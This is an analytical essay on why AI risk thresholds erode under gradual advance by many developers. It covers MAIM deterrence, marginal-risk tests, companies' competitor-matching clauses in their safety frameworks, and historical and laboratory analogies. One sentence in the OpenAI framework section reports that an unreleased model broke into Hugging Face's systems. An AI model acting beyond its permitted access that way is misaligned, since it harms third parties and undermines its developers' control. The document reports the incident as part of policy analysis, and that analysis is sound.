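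In an early critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney say that MAIM has a "salami slicing problem" because nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as the launch of a nuclear missile. They ask what level of AI development would be too much for China if the United States progresses gradually towards superintelligence. They add that building nuclear weapons is also a clear and visible line, but that is hard to reconcile with what India and Israel did. Nuclear lines were blurrier than the comparison implies, so blurriness alone doesn't show that an AI line would be useless.

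Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the line: nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it, the deterrer can monitor it, and the deterrer can communicate it clearly. A line that fails these conditions is, roughly, incomplete, unverifiable or imprecise. He thinks MAIM's line has trouble meeting all three. The speed-up that AI gives researchers will grow smoothly, so a rival will find it hard to justify claiming that anyone has crossed the line at a given moment. Permitted work, such as automated programming, may also be very close to a decisive advantage, which leaves little room for error.

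Moving the line back to the capability for autonomous research wouldn't solve this. Abecassis argues that AI capabilities advance broadly, so a developer that only wants a better programming model will probably produce a better AI researcher too. Foreign governments would have to follow this progress from a distance. MAIM's defenders answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state needs a line it can monitor before it can make the threat, but would get the means of monitoring only after the threat had worked.

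Arnold objects that evidence of a rival's progress is unreliable. Spies can watch compute, chips and data centres, but a rival may advance through new algorithms, new model designs or better use of data. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead, which could start a conflict. They might also miss a powerful new design, which could let a rival win. Development is also spread across many companies, and spying good enough to track a rival's progress can also steal its secrets, which gives both sides a reason to hide more.

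Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Governments can see factories and large buildings. He acknowledges that this would delay some of AI's other benefits. The line would also be more arbitrary, since no particular number of chips marks the beginning of danger. The same choice arose with Iran, where the line could be drawn at an enrichment level, which inspectors can check, or at a weapon, which they can't.

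### Can a vague line hold?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line announced in advance. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Courts enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably", while tax law, which spells everything out, is notably fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat tied to an empty term such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) wouldn't shape anyone's expectations. But states can start with a somewhat vague line and refine it through regular talks. If the talks fail, a state can use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

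In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney calls automated research a "fuzzy and continuous" line. He thinks the United States could slowly add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs, so that China never saw a clear moment to intervene. But he also suggests that deterrence can work without a clear threshold. NATO has no bright line for shooting down a Russian jet or drone, yet he thinks Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that incursions would go unpunished. He estimates about a 60% chance that China would act if it expected a lone American superintelligence to leave it powerless.

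Both examples suggest that ambiguity helps deter large steps, because nobody wants to find out where the limit was by taking down the power grid. But Russian incursions still happen, and a vague line is weakest against an opponent who advances a little and watches for a reaction.

A rough calculation shows when an ambiguous threshold discourages gradual advance. Suppose a rival is certain to intervene somewhere between a 20% AI share of research and a 100% share, with every point equally likely, and a developer raises its share by four points at a time. The first step carries a 5% risk of intervention. If nothing has happened by 60%, the next step carries a 10% risk, and at 90% it carries 40%, so the developer has more and more reason to stop. But suppose the developer thinks there is only an even chance that the rival will ever act. Each step without intervention then makes it more likely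 that the rival is bluffing, and the risk starts at 2.5% and never reaches 5%, even on the last step. A vague line can restrain gradual progress if developers are sure that it exists, but much less if they doubt that the rival will act.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In June, the company had reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude produced over 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A rival government that set its threshold at AI doing half of Anthropic's research would therefore have concluded that the company was far past it or far short of it, depending on which figure the government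 used.

OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

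Neither company claims that its AI does research fully autonomously, and outside evidence suggests that AI still falls short of that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. On a strict reading, then, nobody has crossed MAIM's line, and no rival had grounds for sabotage at any point between February and August 2026. If Anthropic's figure had risen evenly, it would have grown by about four points a month, and no month would have stood out.

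The figures help Hendrycks and Khoja's case in one respect, because both companies have published measures of the progress that Arnold worried rivals would be unable to see. States could start talks from such measures, agree on one definition and set a threshold below 100%. Hendrycks and Khoja expect transparency to make earlier thresholds possible. But the companies assess themselves and publish voluntarily, so one that expected foreign sabotage at 50% would have a strong reason to publish a lower number, or none.

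Their claim that early responses mark the line is also in tension with their claim that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. They argue that the risk of sabotage deters a project whether or not anyone knows who carried it out. That may be right for deterring the project as a whole, but a developer whose training run fails for no obvious reason learns nothing about where a line is unless it knows that a rival interfered, and why. Marking a line therefore requires open sabotage, which is the riskiest kind. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, which he admits are a small sample, the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage on each other's projects. It became a routine burden that slowed both sides, but neither halted.

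Each of the lines discussed so far leaves room for a different kind of small step.

| Threshold | Main weakness | Small step it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²⁵ in the EU, 10²⁶ in California) | Incomplete, and the number is arbitrary | Training just under the number with better algorithms, distilling a larger model, or allowing more attempts per task |
| Score on a capability test | Imprecise, because of noise and the elicitation gap | Releasing a model whose gain over the last one falls within measurement error |
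| A company's judgement that it "cannot rule out" a danger | Hard to verify from outside | Accepting slightly weaker evidence of safety for each new model |
| Fully autonomous AI research | Incomplete and hard to verify | Raising AI's share of the work while people remain formally in charge |
| Chip production or concentration of compute | Arbitrary | Adding one more data centre of a size that rivals have already accepted |

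## How erosion by many developers differs from one challenger's probing

Any number of developers can use the same gap in a threshold, but the models of gradual advance described so far have a single challenger. The defender in *Salami Tactics* fears further losses because it expects to face the same opponent again.

A regulator watching ten AI developers doesn't face a single challenger. When one company releases a model that solves 47 of 100 hacking tasks, the regulator learns something about that company but almost nothing about the next one. It may be quite sure that the field will reach 65, but it can't attribute that rise to any one company. None of the companies has to want that result, and each could honestly say it would have preferred everyone to stop at 45.

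### What a deterrer saves by punishing one developer

Maass doesn't apply his formula to this case, so this extension is only an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose ten developers each take one step worth 1, so the deterrer loses 10 if nobody stops them. As in the ten-slice example, the deterrer loses 4 each time it retaliates, and retaliation works 80% of the time. If it punishes one developer and the other nine carry on, it loses 4 to save 0.8 on average. If it punished all ten separately, it would lose 40 to save 8 on average.

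One penalty is worth imposing only if it also holds back developers who did not receive it. This spillover, d, is the share of the other nine developers' steps that a successful penalty prevents. The deterrer then saves 0.8 × (1 + 9d) on average, which is more than 4 only if d is above 4/9, or about 44%. Spillover usually comes from reputation, since developers who see one company punished may expect the same treatment.

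For the single challenger, the same 44% was the chance that it would go on to take the other nine slices. With many developers, it is the share of the other nine developers' steps that one penalty has to stop. The deterrer can already be certain that those nine will go ahead, so better intelligence about their plans wouldn't help.

Substitution weakens the case for punishment. If there is a 50% chance that another developer, perhaps one abroad, soon supplies the capability the deterrer has blocked, the saving halves to 0.4 × (1 + 9d). Punishment would then be worthwhile only if d exceeded 1, which is impossible. Even a penalty that deterred all nine other developers (d = 1) would only break even.

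| Chance of substitution | Share of the others' steps that one penalty must prevent |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 44% |
| 10% | more than 51% |
| 25% | more than 63% |
| 40% | more than 81% |
| 50% or higher | punishment never pays |

These results depend on retaliation costing as much as 4. If a penalty cost the deterrer only 0.5, it would gain by punishing every developer individually, although with a 50% chance of substitution it would lose even then. The calculation also treats spillover and substitution as unrelated, which they probably aren't in practice. A national regulator's fine is most likely to worry other companies in its own market, so the substitute is likely to come from a country where companies aren't worried about the fine.

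### How soon a substitute appears

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, using an index that combines results from many capability tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. On a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to exceed the closed model's, the lag was six months.

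The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and leading companies don't release all of their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. For cyber skills alone, Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at six to seven months.

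A competing closed model can arrive much sooner. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each released at least one model scoring between 155 and 157 on the index in the ten weeks from 5 February to 16 April 2026. The differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. If a deterrer had blocked one of these models, customers could have bought a very similar one from another company, though models with equal overall scores can differ in a particular skill such as hacking.

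A substitute may also come from a developer whose model falls below a compute threshold. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the European threshold. It scored 148 in January 2026. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold, and scored 126.

A deterrer that stops one developer usually gains time, from a few weeks to most of a year. The value of that time depends on what people can do with it. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software and companies need three months to fix them, a four-month delay is very valuable. If the danger is help with biological weapons, and better defences would take five years to build, the same delay does little. The chance of substitution by another developer depends on the period considered, and may be close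 to zero over one week and close to one over two years.

### Who probes, and who learns from it

A single challenger that tests a threshold keeps what it learns. Maass notes that even a failed attempt can yield useful intelligence about how much the other side cares. When one of ten developers tests a threshold, the other nine get the same information without testing it themselves.

A group of developers may be more hesitant than a single challenger because each developer gains only from its own steps. Suppose the deterrer is equally likely to punish every step or none. An unpunished step is worth 1 to whoever takes it, and punishment brings a loss of 3 and ends the attempt. A challenger planning ten steps expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, so it tries. If ten developers each have one step to take, each expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so each would rather wait for another to go first.

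But one developer can be enough to break the threshold. A developer that puts the chance of punishment at 20% expects a net gain of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and goes ahead. If each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of being that confident, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them is. If that developer goes unpunished, the other nine conclude that the deterrer was bluffing and follow. The threshold then fails because the least cautious developer guessed that punishment was unlikely, perhaps without considering where the others would end up.

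### Blame and assurances

A lasting rivalry makes governments suspicious. Maass lists several reasons leaders tend to overestimate a rival's ambitions, including the strain of a crisis and the habit of attributing an opponent's unwelcome actions to hostility. Suspicion can cause needless wars, but it also leads a defender to resist early. Ten companies, some popular and based in the deterrer's own country, are unlikely to provoke the same alarm.

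A single challenger can also offer something in return for being left alone, as the United States did when it promised Spain a firm Mexican border. If one of ten AI developers promises to stop at 49 tasks, that promise doesn't bind the other nine. A regulator could get promises from all ten, but a new company could then enter the market without making one.

It is also hard to say who is to blame. The developer whose model scored 51 crossed the limit, but it added no more than the two developers before it. Punishing that developer alone seems arbitrary, but punishing all three would include two that stayed within the rules. If a criminal later uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, investigators may not be able to tell which of several similar models helped. Each company can then argue that the attack would have happened without its own model, which may well be true, unlike Madison's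 excuses over Florida.

### Published weights

An open-weight release is the hardest step to undo, because copies survive even if the company withdraws the original. The company can't add filters to them or turn away suspicious users, and anyone can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI has found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. A regulator therefore can't rely on finding the copies in large data centres.

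Under a literal reading of Maass's rule, a deterrer would never respond to such a release. With many developers, a response can still be worthwhile, because most of a penalty's benefit can come from its effect on others. Suppose a penalty can't recall the weights but still has an 80% chance of being enforced and noticed. The saving is then 0.8 × 9d, which exceeds 4 if d, the share of the others' steps that the penalty prevents, is above 5/9. That raises the required share from 44% to about 56%, so irreversibility is a smaller obstacle than substitution in this example.

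Once one company has openly released a model that solves 51 tasks, stopping another from selling an equivalent model achieves almost nothing, because people can use the released one instead. Competitors can also build on the released model, which makes their next step cheaper. A state that seizes an island leaves the neighbouring islands as they were, whereas one open release can undo the restraint of nine other companies. Deterrence therefore has to work before publication, when the deterrer may not have seen the final model and the company may not have finished testing it.

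### Pressure from competitors

Maass's challenger compares taking a slice with leaving things as they are, whereas a developer compares releasing a model with letting a competitor release one first. Some companies' safety frameworks allow for this through matching clauses, which let the company relax safeguards because of what competitors have done.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies an extreme version, a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence. The winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster would ruin both. In Tan's model, the size of the disaster has no effect on the players' decisions, so a worse one would not make them more careful.

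In a simplified example, the first player to deploy wins a prize worth 10 but creates a 5% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 1,000. If a rival is about to deploy, a player who goes first expects 10 − 50 = −40, while one who waits expects −50, because it faces the same risk without the prize. Going first is better by 10, and would still be better by 10 if each player stood to lose a million. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

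A penalty that falls only on the player who deploys does not cancel out in this way. A fine above 10 would make waiting the better choice, and Tan likewise concludes that large enough private liability could close the region. The deterrer in this model can't rely on developers' fear of disaster, but it can still change their behaviour by threatening a penalty.

The winner-takes-all assumption fits today's market poorly, since four companies reached nearly the same score within ten weeks. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way and the rival won't stop. Tan explains that Abraham, Kavner and Moon had earlier studied the choice before a race begins, and found that both players could stably hold back if the harm from a disaster outweighed the advantage of going first.

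### The Spratly Islands

The closest historical case is the Spratly Islands, a group of islets and reefs in the South China Sea that China, Taiwan, Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines each claim in whole or in part. Rapp-Hooper (2015), in *America's Security Role in the South China Sea*, told Congress that the claimants began setting up outposts in the 1950s and that Malaysia was adding land to one reef in 1983. Shear (2015), a senior Pentagon official, counted 48 Vietnamese outposts, eight Chinese, eight Philippine, five Malaysian and one Taiwanese, and described the result as a "tit-for-tat dynamic".

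In 2002 China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed a declaration promising self-restraint, but it did not expressly forbid building on reefs that a country already held. Vietnam was the most active builder from 2009 to 2014, adding about 60 acres. China then added 2,000 acres at seven sites in little more than a year, more than all the other claimants combined had ever built.

When other countries objected, China pointed to its neighbours' construction. Rapp-Hooper observed that Vietnam's much smaller projects supported China's claim that it was only catching up. AMTI, a Washington research group that measures the islands from satellite images, later put Vietnam's total at just over 120 acres and China's at almost 3,000, and noted that Vietnam had ignored American requests to stop. The Philippines announced a halt to construction in 2014, but decided the following March to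 renovate its facilities on Thitu Island.

Vietnam eventually built on a similar scale to China. According to AMTI, it had created 2,236 acres in the Spratlys by March 2025, compared with more than 3,500 for China. Beijing had said almost nothing about this work until February 2025, when it protested against a Vietnamese runway. AMTI later put Vietnam's total at about 2,771 acres by spring 2026. Pollock and Symon (2026), in *Could Vietnam's new South China Sea bases open a 'Pandora's box'*, reported that the work had spread to all 21 reefs and shoals Vietnam holds, and raised the prospect of competitive island building.

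In October 2025, China started major dredging at Antelope Reef, where AMTI measured about 1,490 acres of new land. The reef is in the Paracels, so its acreage doesn't belong in a comparison of the Spratlys. Vietnam called the work "completely illegal", but The Straits Times' *China bolsters South China Sea push with new island runway* describes the wider regional response as limited.

The Spratlys resemble collective erosion by AI developers in that nobody planned the overall result and each country's building gave the others an excuse to build. But the same five claimants have faced one another for decades, which is the kind of lasting rivalry Maass requires, and China's 2,000 acres were not a marginal step. The United States asked everybody to stop without taking a side on who owned the islands, which is much weaker than a deterrent threat. The case also lacks substitution, because China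 doesn't automatically gain an equivalent reef if Vietnam leaves one alone, whereas a blocked AI company's customers can often go elsewhere.

### Experiments with a shared danger point

Economists have used laboratory games to study whether a group can avoid a shared danger when no authority governs it. In the climate version, each player receives money and can spend some of it on cutting imaginary emissions. If the group spends too little, it crosses a dangerous threshold and everyone suffers a heavy loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what the players knew about this threshold.

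*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that cooperation to avoid a threshold was "virtually assured" when players knew where it was, even when they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they did not know its location, the game turned back into a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by contributing less, whatever the others do.

Suppose ten players each lose 15 unless the group contributes at least 100. If everyone contributes 10, a player who gives only 9 saves 1 and loses 15, so nobody cuts back. Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150. When the group has contributed 100, one more unit lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 0.15 to the player who contributes it, less than the 1 they give up, so no player will add it, even though it is worth 1.5 to the group.

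Narrowing the range restores cooperation. If the required total lies between 95 and 105, each unit contributed lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.5 to the player who contributes it. The incentive changes when the range is 15 units wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a similar dividing line, with collective action succeeding when uncertainty is small and failing when it is large. Their laboratory results strongly supported the prediction.

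Other experiments had similar results. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold. Groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain, and worst when players did not know how likely each possible value was. Early signals that players were willing to contribute helped. The review section of *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* adds that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups with no threshold. Warning people about a danger point may therefore be useful even if nobody can locate it.

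AI developers are more like the players who did not know the odds. Nobody knows at what test score AI-assisted attacks would become much more damaging, or can reliably estimate how likely any given score is to be that point. On this evidence, shared fear of a danger point would only weakly restrain ten developers.

The experiments seem to conflict with Tan's model, in which a shared disaster never restrains anyone, but the two differ in whether a player's own choice affects the outcome. In the experiments, when the threshold is known and everyone else has paid, one player's failure to pay brings on the disaster. In Tan's race, the rival creates the same danger whatever the player does. A shared disaster gives a developer reason to hold back only if doing so would make the disaster less likely, which is rarer when another developer would take the same step anyway.

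The analogy with AI is loose in several ways. The laboratory players suffered the loss themselves, while a developer may pass much of the harm on to strangers. Real companies also differ greatly in size, and they would give up profits instead of paying into a fund. Crossing a climate threshold has automatic consequences, but a regulator has to decide to act, so announcing an exact limit is not enough to reproduce the known-threshold result. Developers would also have to believe that the response was nearly as certain as the loss in the experiment.

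### Why many developers may be easier to deter

Punishing a software company is less risky than punishing a great power, because the company usually can't hit back. The company also has less to gain from any one step. In Maass's model, with an 80% chance of reversal, a challenger that plans ten slices and is sure of retaliation expects to keep two, so its losses from the attempt and the punishment together must exceed the value of two slices to deter it. A developer with a single step to take expects to keep 0.2, so a tenth of those losses is enough to deter it. Ten small penalties might then deter as effectively as one very large one, provided that the deterrer can reach all ten developers and competition hasn't raised the value of each step.

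Having many competitors may also stop any one of them from getting far ahead. Rapp-Hooper found that after China's building campaign, its neighbours bought patrol ships and aircraft, trained together and formed new partnerships. The Philippines and Japan held their first combined naval exercise in May 2015. But China's military budget was six times that of all Southeast Asia, and Rapp-Hooper didn't expect the purchases to offset China's advantage. Several neighbours also wanted good relations with Beijing, and Malaysia held its first joint exercise with the Chinese military during the same period.

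If a deterrer fears that one state or company will use AI to dominate the rest, having many developers helps, because rivals quickly match each advance. The four companies with nearly equal scores in early 2026 were each a long way from dominating the others. But if the deterrer fears that criminals will get a dangerous capability, quick matching makes things worse, because each developer that catches up is another supplier to control.

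| | One challenger taking ten steps | Ten developers taking one step each |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The challenger wants more, with or without a detailed plan | Nobody need want the total |
| Fear of further losses | Attaches to a known rival | Attaches to no one in particular |
| An unpunished step | The challenger learns how far it can go | All ten learn it, though only one took the risk |
| Effect of a successful penalty | Can end the whole series | Stops one step, plus any spillover |
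| Substitution | Rare, since only one state can hold a piece of land | Common, within weeks for closed models and months for open ones |
| Blame | Usually clear, though the challenger may deny it | Divided among developers who each added a little |
| Reversal | Possible but expensive | Possible for a hosted model, but not for published weights |
| Competitive pressure | Little, if nobody else can take the slice first | Strong, because waiting may mean losing customers to a rival |
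| Loss needed to deter, in the worked example | More than 2 | More than 0.2 for each developer |

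## How each release changes the standard for the next

A deterrer that faces ten developers has to choose a baseline for judging each new model. If the baseline is the models and tools that people can already get, a developer that releases a slightly more dangerous model also raises the baseline for the next one. The risk a model adds beyond the baseline is its marginal risk, a concept that both researchers and AI companies use. How much a threshold creeps depends largely on who sets the baseline and how often they reset it.

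### How the marginal-risk test works

An argument about open-weight models produced the best-known version of the test. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wanted to know how much danger these models add to what people could already do. They set out six steps. Suppose officials are worried about an open-weight model that is good at hacking (all the numbers here are invented):

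1. Specify the threat. Criminals might use the model to break into hospital computers.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Criminals already break into 200 hospitals a year, using closed models and ordinary hacking tools.
3. Examine the defences that already exist, such as software updates and backups.
4. Gather evidence of what the release would add. Tests suggest ten more break-ins a year, an increase of 5%.
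5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition. If a cheap update would stop most of the new attacks, the release matters less.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty. The true increase might be anywhere between zero and thirty.

These steps cover what officials should look at, but not how much added risk is too much. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework sets no exact criteria for the assessment. Two people could agree on all six answers and still disagree about whether to allow the release.

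The choice of baseline can matter even more. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, describes an earlier policy brief that offered two baselines, closed models and the technology that existed before them. Suppose criminals broke into 100 hospitals a year before anyone sold AI models. Closed models raise the number to 200, and a new model raises it to 210. That is 5% more than with closed models alone but 110% more than with the older technology. Both figures are correct, and a developer that wants approval will prefer the 5%.

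Read literally, the 2024 framework measures risk against a baseline with no open models. The tenth open release therefore faces the same comparison as the first, except that closed models may have improved in the meantime. The baseline shifts with open releases only when a developer counts earlier ones as already available. The developer often decides whether to count them, because companies do the assessments under their own safety frameworks.

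### How a moving baseline hides the total

Suppose a regulator refuses any release that raises the risk by more than 10%, and each of ten releases raises it by 5%. If the regulator compares each release with the one before, all ten pass. If it compares each release with the starting point, it refuses the second, because two 5% increases compound to 10.25%.

| Release | Risk after the release (start = 100) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
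|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 110.25 | 5% | 10.25% |
| 3rd | 115.8 | 5% | 15.8% |
| 5th | 127.6 | 5% | 27.6% |
| 10th | 162.9 | 5% | 62.9% |

In the hospital example, that takes the number of break-ins from 200 a year to about 326. The steps also get bigger, even though each counts as a 5% increase. The first release adds ten break-ins a year and the tenth adds nearly sixteen.

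If every release added ten break-ins, the test would become easier to pass each time. The tenth release would raise the total from 290 to 300, an increase of 3.4%, so it would look safer than the first even though it did the same damage.

A stricter limit on each step wouldn't easily solve this. To keep ten releases within a total increase of 10%, the regulator would have to limit each one to just under 1%, and tests are far too noisy to detect a change that small.

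Substitution can also hide the total increase in risk if the baseline includes unreleased models. Suppose four companies have equally capable models ready in the same month, and together these would raise the risk by 5%. Each model has a marginal risk of zero when measured against the other three.

### What the test gets right

Without a baseline, people would blame a new model for dangers that already existed. Suppose criminals use it to write 1,000 fraudulent email campaigns in a year, and 970 of those would have gone out anyway. A regulator that counts all 1,000 will greatly overstate how much fraud it would prevent by blocking the model. Blocking the model would also mean losing its benefits. For open models, according to Kapoor and colleagues, these include innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power.

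The framework also helps explain why people disagree about misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had covered different steps of the analysis and made different assumptions. The framework explained why the marginal risk was low in some cases, but the researchers also found that work on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models, which does not mean the risk is small. A regulator that requires evidence of added danger before it acts will let a model through when that evidence is missing, and the model will then become part of the baseline for the next.

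The test is a reasonable way to judge whether blocking one model, and no others, would make much difference, but it can't be used to decide whether a deterrer should accept the whole series of releases.

### Matching clauses in company frameworks

Some companies have built the comparison with competitors into their own rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays the same however many models other companies release. But when OpenAI's internal advisory group decides whether the safeguards on such a model are good enough, it also considers the risk from other companies' models, so competitors' releases can change what safeguards OpenAI requires.

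The framework also has a matching clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

Anthropic gave competitors much more weight in its policy in 2026. In the May 2025 version, it said it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it couldn't show that its safeguards met the required standard. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

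Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it loses that lead or can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Otherwise, it promises only to consider a pause.

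| Provision | What triggers it | What the company may do | What it must disclose or approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: adjusting safeguards | A competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms this | Lower its safeguards in that area, if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and they remain more protective than the competitor's | A public acknowledgement, and information to back up the claim that its safeguards are stronger |
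| Anthropic: ending a delay | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Resume development and deployment | Its reasoning about risks and benefits, in a report every three to six months |
| Anthropic: marginal risk analysis | Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry | Go ahead, partly on the ground that other companies' systems pose risks anyway | A comparison with competitors, its effect on the decision, the benefits, and Anthropic's efforts to warn the public; board and trust approval if the analysis plays a major role |

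The trust is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk. This guards against the problem in the ten-release example if Anthropic judges the absolute risk correctly.

OpenAI can't use its clause secretly without breaking it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026 the company decided its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, but responded with stronger safeguards. The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less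 careful companies continue, had not yet arisen. Its February rewrite therefore responded to something it expected competitors to do.

Anthropic had another reason for the rewrite, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could require very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This is a serious argument for conditional promises. A company that is certain to break a strict rule once following it becomes expensive may be more honest about its models under a looser one. But a looser rule also removes much of the pressure the strict one was supposed to create.

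Google DeepMind's position is looser and less explicit than OpenAI's clause, which states a trigger and conditions. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) presented its recommended security levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. ConductAtlas, summarising the company's framework, reports that Google DeepMind believes its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too. The company could cite this as a reason to relax them if others don't. How a company announces changes also matters. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, that version was the only one the company published without a press release.

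Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 includes the comparison with other developers' models in the threshold itself. Whether a model reaches the levels that restrict its release depends on how far it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If criminals could already carry out the scenario with another company's model, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable anything. It would then not need a clause that relaxes its safeguards, because the model would never have reached the threshold.

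### How two clauses can feed each other

Matching clauses can let two companies keep raising each other's limits, even though such a clause looks harmless when only one company has it. Suppose companies A and B both promise not to release a model that scores above 50 on a hacking test unless a competitor already sells a comparable one, meaning one that scores within two points. B already sells a model that scores 49, so A may release one that scores 51. B may then release one that scores 53, and A one that scores 55. If this continues, the best model scores 65 after eight releases, and neither company has broken its promise.

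OpenAI's clause is harder to exploit because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the competitor it cites. If two companies both had this rule and could measure each other's safeguards exactly, they couldn't take turns loosening them. The more careful company could loosen its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than the other's, but the other company would then have no weaker competitor to cite.

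Measurement errors can restart the cycle. Suppose companies A and B each block 90% of dangerous requests, but each underestimates the other's rate by five points and may lower its own rate to one point above that estimate. A believes B blocks 85%, so it lowers its own rate to 86%. B then believes A blocks 81% and lowers its rate to 82%. A then goes down to 78% and B to 74%. At every stage, each company believes it is the more careful one. OpenAI's promise to share supporting information could correct such errors, but only if the competitor is equally open.

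OpenAI's and Anthropic's actual clauses could interact through a third company. If a competitor released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own. Anthropic would then lack strong evidence that all its competitors had contained the risk, so its promise to match them wouldn't apply. If Anthropic released a model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI could have another reason to adjust its own. Anthropic says it will keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever other companies do, which limits how far this can go.

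Anthropic's condition about competitors also becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If each one independently has a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 66% with four competitors and 43% with eight.

Matching competitors can also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar expense, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices because those practices attract staff and sometimes customers. He acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

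In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next AI model by six weeks without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it also put off the general release of some of its most advanced models. These decisions show that a company can hold back when its rules don't require it to. But because they were voluntary, Anthropic could also reverse them.

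### Whether people notice gradual change

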